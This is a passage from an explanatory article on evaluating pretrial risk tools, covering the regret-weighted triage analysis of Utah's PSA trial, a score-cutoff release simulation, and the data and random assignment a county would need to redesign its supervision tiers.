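| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest |

Cash bail prevents an arrest only in the preventable group. A risk score estimates only the combined chance that a person is in the preventable or hopeless group, since people in both would be rearrested after release. A triage score would estimate a person's chance of belonging to each of the four groups.

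Nobody can observe a person's group, because each person gets only one decision. The researchers get around this with an additive formula, which adds the value of what happened to the value of what would have happened under the other decision. They express these values as losses, with an arrest after release set at 1. Cash bail and an arrest after cash bail each have their own loss. The formula also adds a loss for regret whenever the rejected option would have ended without an arrest.

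For example, suppose that an arrest costs 1 under either decision, and that cash bail and regret each cost 0.1.

| Group | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail | Effect of choosing cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 worse |
| Backlash | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 worse |
| Preventable | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 better |
| Hopeless | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 worse |

Suppose that 30 of 100 people would be rearrested after release and 30 after cash bail. The group could be 70 safe and 30 hopeless people, in which case cash bail for everyone is worse by 10 in total. It could also be 60 safe, 10 backlash, 10 preventable and 20 hopeless people. Cash bail would then prevent 10 arrests and cause 10 others, so it would again be worse by 10. The formula gives the same total for any mix with the same two arrest rates. Researchers can estimate those rates, but not the mix.

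This convenience limits a committee's choices. For instance, the committee cannot give extra weight to arrests that cash bail causes, because that would require knowing how many people are in the backlash group.

When there are only two decisions, a formula without regret can represent the same preferences by using different costs, as Imai and colleagues note. In the example, a committee could drop regret, lower the cost of cash bail from 0.1 to about 0.09, and make all the same choices. Regret matters more when judges have three or more options, as in Utah, where they could order ROR, low cash bail, high cash bail or detention without bail. A fully general formula for those four options needs 64 values, and the additive version needs 16.

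### What the Utah data show

The Utah analysis, which used the simpler choice between ROR and cash bail, depends on three main assumptions. The first, which the Dane County analysis also made, is that the PSA affects people only through the judge's decision. This assumption is safer in Utah, where defendants couldn't know whether the judge had seen a score.

The second assumption is that the researchers have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. Imai and colleagues consider this plausible because they obtained the same material the judges had, including the officers' sworn statements. They used a language model to turn those statements into numbers the analysis could adjust for. This makes the assumption better supported than is usual for court data, but it still depends on whether the numbers capture what the judge took from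 the text.

Third, for every kind of case, the data must include examples of each decision a judge could make. Without the PSA, judges set cash bail for about 82 percent of people, so for some serious charges the data may include almost nobody released on recognizance for comparison.

The results are separate maps for missed court, new arrests and new violent arrests. They show which decisions do better under different weights for harms such as cash bail, and they support no single verdict on the PSA. Judges without the PSA set cash bail more often, so the more weight the formula gives cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA do better. Giving more weight to a failure after cash bail generally favours the PSA as well, but the pattern reverses for violent arrests when the formula includes no regret. A little regret widens the range of weights at which the PSA does better, but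 more regret weakens that effect. For some weights, the data are too uncertain to favour either side.

A simpler calculation uses the trial's raw rates, 5.3 fewer cash bail orders and 0.8 more rearrests per 100 people, and doesn't rely on the second and third assumptions. If both figures were exact, the PSA would be preferable whenever a cash bail order was considered more than about 0.15 times as harmful as a rearrest. If the true increase in rearrests was 2.3 per 100, the top of its margin of error, that threshold would rise to about 0.43. A committee would favour the PSA in either case if it considered bail nearly as harmful as a rearrest, but would have no clear reason to favour it if it considered bail almost harmless.

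Imai and colleagues also searched for the best simple decision rule, limited to two levels of yes-or-no questions, under each set of weights on the outcomes. Depending on the weights, the best rule used more cash bail than judges did, or much less. An ordinary risk score gives no weight to a missed court date after cash bail, which makes bail look better than it is. When the researchers gave those missed dates some weight and included a little regret, the best rule used substantially less cash bail.

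They did not build a working triage score for Utah or anywhere else. They leave the use of such a score in courts to future work with policymakers, who would have to supply the costs.

### A simulation that sets release by score

In *Smart decarceration*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque asked what would happen if a county released everyone at or below a certain NCA score and detained everyone else. They used records for 28,188 people admitted to jail in a large southeastern county in 2017 and 2018, counting only each person's first admission. The county released 19,989 of them before trial and detained the other 8,199 throughout.

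Because of selective labels, the researchers had to impute, or fill in with predictions, whether each detained person would have been rearrested if released. They based the predictions on 18 facts about each person, such as age, charge and past convictions. They used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by such facts. They also used it to fill in outcomes for 2,139 released people whose arrest data were incomplete.

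The table compares each rule with the county's actual practice, under which 4,334 released people had a new arrest.

| People released | Change in number detained | Change in new arrests |
|---|---|---|
| NCA score of 1 | +155% | −78% |
| NCA score of 3 or less | −7% | −13% |
| NCA score of 4 or less | −69% | +24% |
| NCA score of 5 or less | −92% | +39% |
| Everyone | −100% | +46% |

A cutoff of 3 appears to improve on the judges' decisions, with 565 fewer people detained and about 560 fewer arrests. Each of the other rules does better on one measure and worse on the other. Moving the cutoff from 3 to 4 would release about 5,000 more people and lead to about 1,600 more arrests, or roughly one additional arrest for every three additional people released. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a county weighs detention against arrests, many of which may be for minor offences.

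The improvement at a cutoff of 3 depends on the imputed arrests. The rule would release about 4,700 people whom the county had detained, and detain about 4,100 whom it had released. Most of the arrests it would avoid by detaining people actually happened, but all the arrests among the newly released people are predicted. By the study's estimates, roughly one in five of the newly released people would be rearrested. If the true rate were about three in ten, the rule would not reduce arrests.

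The predicted arrest rates for detained people were close to the recorded rates for released people with the same score, which DeMichele and colleagues take as support for the method. But the model was trained on released people, so it would tend to predict similar rates for detained people whether or not those predictions were correct. Four other imputation methods gave similar results, but none of these methods could detect whether judges had detained people for reasons missing from the records. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that they had no data on people's finances or gang ties.

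The study also measured only new arrests, so it can't show how the cutoff would affect court attendance. It assumes that courts would follow the rule every time, although judges in the Utah trial agreed with their matrix less than half the time. The rule would detain 27 percent of people based on a score alone, which conflicts with the requirement for legal grounds and a hearing.

A cutoff of 3 would substantially reduce the number of white people detained but barely change the number of Black people detained. It would therefore widen the racial gap in detention, even though it looks better for the county as a whole. Arrests would rise among white people and fall among Black people.

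### What a county would need

None of the three papers describes a court that has redrawn its tiers with these methods. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that counties could run a simulation like theirs before adopting a tool. Virginia used outcome data to rebuild its levels in 2016, but it used failure rates under existing supervision, which don't show what effect a different level would have. Montana replaced the success rates beside its matrix but did not change any of its cells.

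A county that wanted to choose tiers by their effects would need more than the usual validation data.

| Data | Why the county needs it |
|---|---|
| Scores, charge and recommended tier | To place each person in a cell of the matrix |
| Conditions ordered and contacts that took place | To separate supervision that failed from supervision that never happened |
| Days at liberty and number of hearings | To separate higher risk from more chances to fail |
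| Type of missed date and seriousness of any new charge | To give different failures different costs |
| Some people assigned by chance to the next tier up or down | To learn how they respond to a tier the matrix would not have given them |

Random assignment is the hardest part. A trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 30 to 25 percent. If one cell of the matrix received 60 people a month, enrolment would take about three and a half years. Counties could shorten this by pooling cells along the same boundary, or by running a joint trial with neighbouring counties that use the same tiers.

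The committee would also have to decide how much weight to give each burden and harm, and its members are unlikely to agree. A defence lawyer may count a month of check-ins as a serious burden, while a prosecutor may consider it trivial. The committee could calculate the best tier for each cell under both sets of weights before debating them. If the same tier is best under both, the disagreement doesn't affect that cell, and the committee can concentrate on the others.
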